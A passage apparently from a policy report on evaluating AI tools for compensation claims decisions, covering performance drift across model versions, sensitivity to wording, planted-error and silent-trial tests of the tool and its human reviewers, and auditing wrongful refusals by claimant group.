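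A good result can also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the nested rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 per cent between March and April 2026, while its name stayed the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a drop for Claude Opus 5, which rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs but only 12 in a later one. It is unclear from the data whether the model had changed or whether its answers vary more than the first three runs revealed. Either way, an office that tested a model only once, in January, would not know how it behaves in June. The office should rerun its cases regularly and after every update.

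### Whether wording changes the result

Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and the answers varied with the phrasing. According to Posner and Saran, Choi also found that models disagreed substantially with each other. Purushothama, Min and colleagues similarly found in *Not ready for the bench* that subtle changes to a prompt altered models' judgements about what legal texts mean. Both sets of experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

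*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for some of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Older tests often mark an answer wrong if it uses a synonym or paraphrase of the expected words. When Hua and colleagues used AI graders that could recognise such answers, scores varied much less between prompts. This explains less of Choi's result, because the conclusions themselves differed. GPT-5 seems steadier, at least on one problem. In one repeat, Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly, and it still applied the expected law every time.

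Most of these studies varied the question, but in a claims office the question stays the same and the claimants' writing varies. The office could prepare three versions of Reed's statement with identical facts: one in his own plain words, one with spelling mistakes, and one as a solicitor would write it. If the solicitor's version gets £31,000 and the misspelt one gets £25,000, both offers are within the range, but the £6,000 difference is due to the writing. The Windrush scheme's critics suspect that its human caseworkers also respond to presentation, so the office should give the same three statements to its own staff.

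### Testing the tool and the staff together

A model that does well on practice files may still cause harm when an office uses it, because staff can accept its mistakes or overrule it when it is right. Three kinds of test could measure this, though nobody appears to have published results for redress claims.

In a planted-error test, the office puts mistakes into some of the model's drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. The mistakes should resemble ones the model makes. A draft of Reed's decision might state that he left the home in 1955, treat the "fall" as established, or cite a rule that does not exist. Some mistakes should be omissions, such as leaving the school roll out of the search results, because omissions are the hardest for reviewers to notice. The office should use copies of closed claims so no planted mistake can reach a claimant.

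Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of planted errors. If they do equally well with real errors, 20 wrong decisions get through. But reviewers may also change drafts that were right. If they make 40 of the other 950 wrong, the office makes 60 wrong decisions, more than the 50 it would have made by accepting every draft. The test therefore needs some correct drafts that look odd, as well as faulty ones that look normal. It also needs many planted errors, because if reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

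The office can also run the tool on live claims without letting it affect the outcomes. Staff decide as usual and never see the tool's output. Afterwards, a panel reviews the claims on which staff and the tool disagreed, without knowing which decision was the tool's. The panel should also review a sample of the claims on which staff and the tool agreed, because both may have missed the same register entry.

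An office can't ethically ignore what it learns from such a trial. If the silent tool finds Reed's name in a register that the caseworker overlooked, the office shouldn't wait until the trial ends to act, because Reed may be dead by then. The office should record both decisions first and then have someone check every disagreement before a refusal goes out.

Running the tool silently shows how well it performs alone, but staff will behave differently once they can see its output. The next step is to assign claims at random to staff who have the tool and staff who don't, and have the panel check a sample from each group. This would show whether an alert finds more of the right cases or just makes advisers more willing to agree with it, which New Zealand's figures don't show.

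After launch, the office should audit refusals and appeals by group, including people without a lawyer, people with few records, people who have changed their names and people in prison, as well as by the usual categories of sex, age and ethnicity. Appeals alone can give a false picture of how often each group is wrongly refused. Suppose the scheme refuses 150 people with lawyers and 150 without, and 60 refusals in each group are wrong. Among the people with lawyers, 75 appeal and 30 win, but among those without, only 15 appeal and six win.

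Thirty people with lawyers remain wrongly refused, compared with 54 without. The published figures would still look fair, because the two groups have the same number of refusals and 40 per cent of appeals succeed in both. To find the wrongful refusals, the office has to take a random sample of refusals from each group, including people who never appealed, and have someone decide those claims again from the original records.
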